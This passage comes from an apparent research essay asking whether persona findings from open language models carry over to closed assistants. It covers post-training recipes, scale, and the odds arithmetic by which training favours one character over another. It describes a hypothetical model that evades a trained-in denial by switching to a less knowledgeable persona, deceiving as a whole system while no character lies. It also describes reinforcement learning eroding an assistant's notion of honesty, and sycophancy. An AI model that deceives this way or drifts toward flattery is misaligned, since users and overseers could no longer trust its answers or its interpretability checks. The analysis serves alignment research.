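They also give an example of a possibility in between. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Its developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the system as a whole is deceptive, but a researcher looking for a lying character would find nothing wrong because no character is lying.

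More post-training gives a model more chances to learn abilities that its base model lacked. Systems that learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone pursue a goal very well without any human character to draw on. For language models, the evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one 2025 study in which models struggled to learn new encryption schemes, which fits the view that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities. In another study, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

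"The Persona Selection Model" predicts that a very large increase in post-training will make assistants less like their base models. It also reports that post-training grew substantially in 2025 and that the persona selection model seemed no less useful that year. This is an impression, not a measurement, though it comes from researchers with better access to closed models than their critics have. The paper also warns that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned in post-training, so current methods could make persona selection look like a more complete explanation of assistants than it is.

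One commenter, drawing on the scenario AI 2027, expects reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually, for example by changing what "honest" means to it whenever honesty gets in the way of a task. The Assistant would still descend from a character in the pretraining data, but studying that character would reveal less and less about the Assistant.

None of this separates the effect of more post-training from the effect of a larger base model. Beckmann and Butlin estimate that frontier systems are at least 20 times the size of Llama 3 70B, and Marks and colleagues list the effect of scale as a question that needs more work.

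### The confound that a better base model can't remove

Even if Meta or DeepSeek released a base model exactly as capable as the one behind Claude, outsiders would still not know how Anthropic turns its own base model into Claude.

Let f(b, k) be the strength of some trait after applying post-training recipe k to base model b. The difference between a closed assistant and an open one has two parts:

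f(b_closed, k_closed) − f(b_open, k_open) = [f(b_closed, k_open) − f(b_open, k_open)] + [f(b_closed, k_closed) − f(b_closed, k_open)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the base model, and the second is the effect of changing the recipe. A better open base model would shrink only the first.

Closed assistants could differ greatly from the open models used in persona research. They probably get far more reinforcement learning than most of those models, but their developers don't publish full training recipes. One example is character training, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls "largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid 2026," noting that nobody yet knows its main trade-offs.

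The persona selection model itself implies that the training recipe matters more as training goes on. Suppose a base model makes a candid assistant 100 times as likely as a flattering one, and each training reply multiplies the odds in favor of the flatterer by 1.01. The two are equally likely after about 463 replies. After 2,000 replies, the flatterer is more than four million times as likely. If another base model favored the candid assistant by 1,000 to 1 at the start, the flatterer would still be about 440,000 times as likely after the same training. Real training doesn't work this neatly, but the starting odds matter less as it continues.

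Even if post-training only selects among existing characters, a lot of it can erase the differences in how often characters appear that researchers measure in base models. The remaining question is which characters the model can write at all.

Researchers can partly make up for not knowing a closed assistant's post-training recipe by applying several very different recipes to one open base model. A finding that holds across all of them is more likely to hold for the closed assistant too. Including a recipe with much more reinforcement learning than academic projects normally use would help.

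### One finding that should carry over and one that may not

Of the findings from open models, the reuse of pretraining's directions for personality traits is the most likely to hold for closed assistants. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found this reuse in OLMo-3 and, with exceptions, in Apertus. The feature comparisons, including the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, also support it. Reuse makes sense because a model needs to represent traits like cruelty and flattery to predict human writing, and post-training is unlikely to build a second representation of a trait the model already represents. Much longer reinforcement learning could weaken this reuse, but it would have to replace many representations that already work.

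Their finding that preference optimization accounts for most of the suppression of harmful traits is much less secure. It comes from OLMo-3's training recipe, and the Apertus results don't clearly confirm it. A closed developer may use a different method, apply it in a different order, or follow it with months of reinforcement learning that rewards something else. Outsiders can only guess whether Claude's sycophancy fell at the same stage as OLMo-3's.
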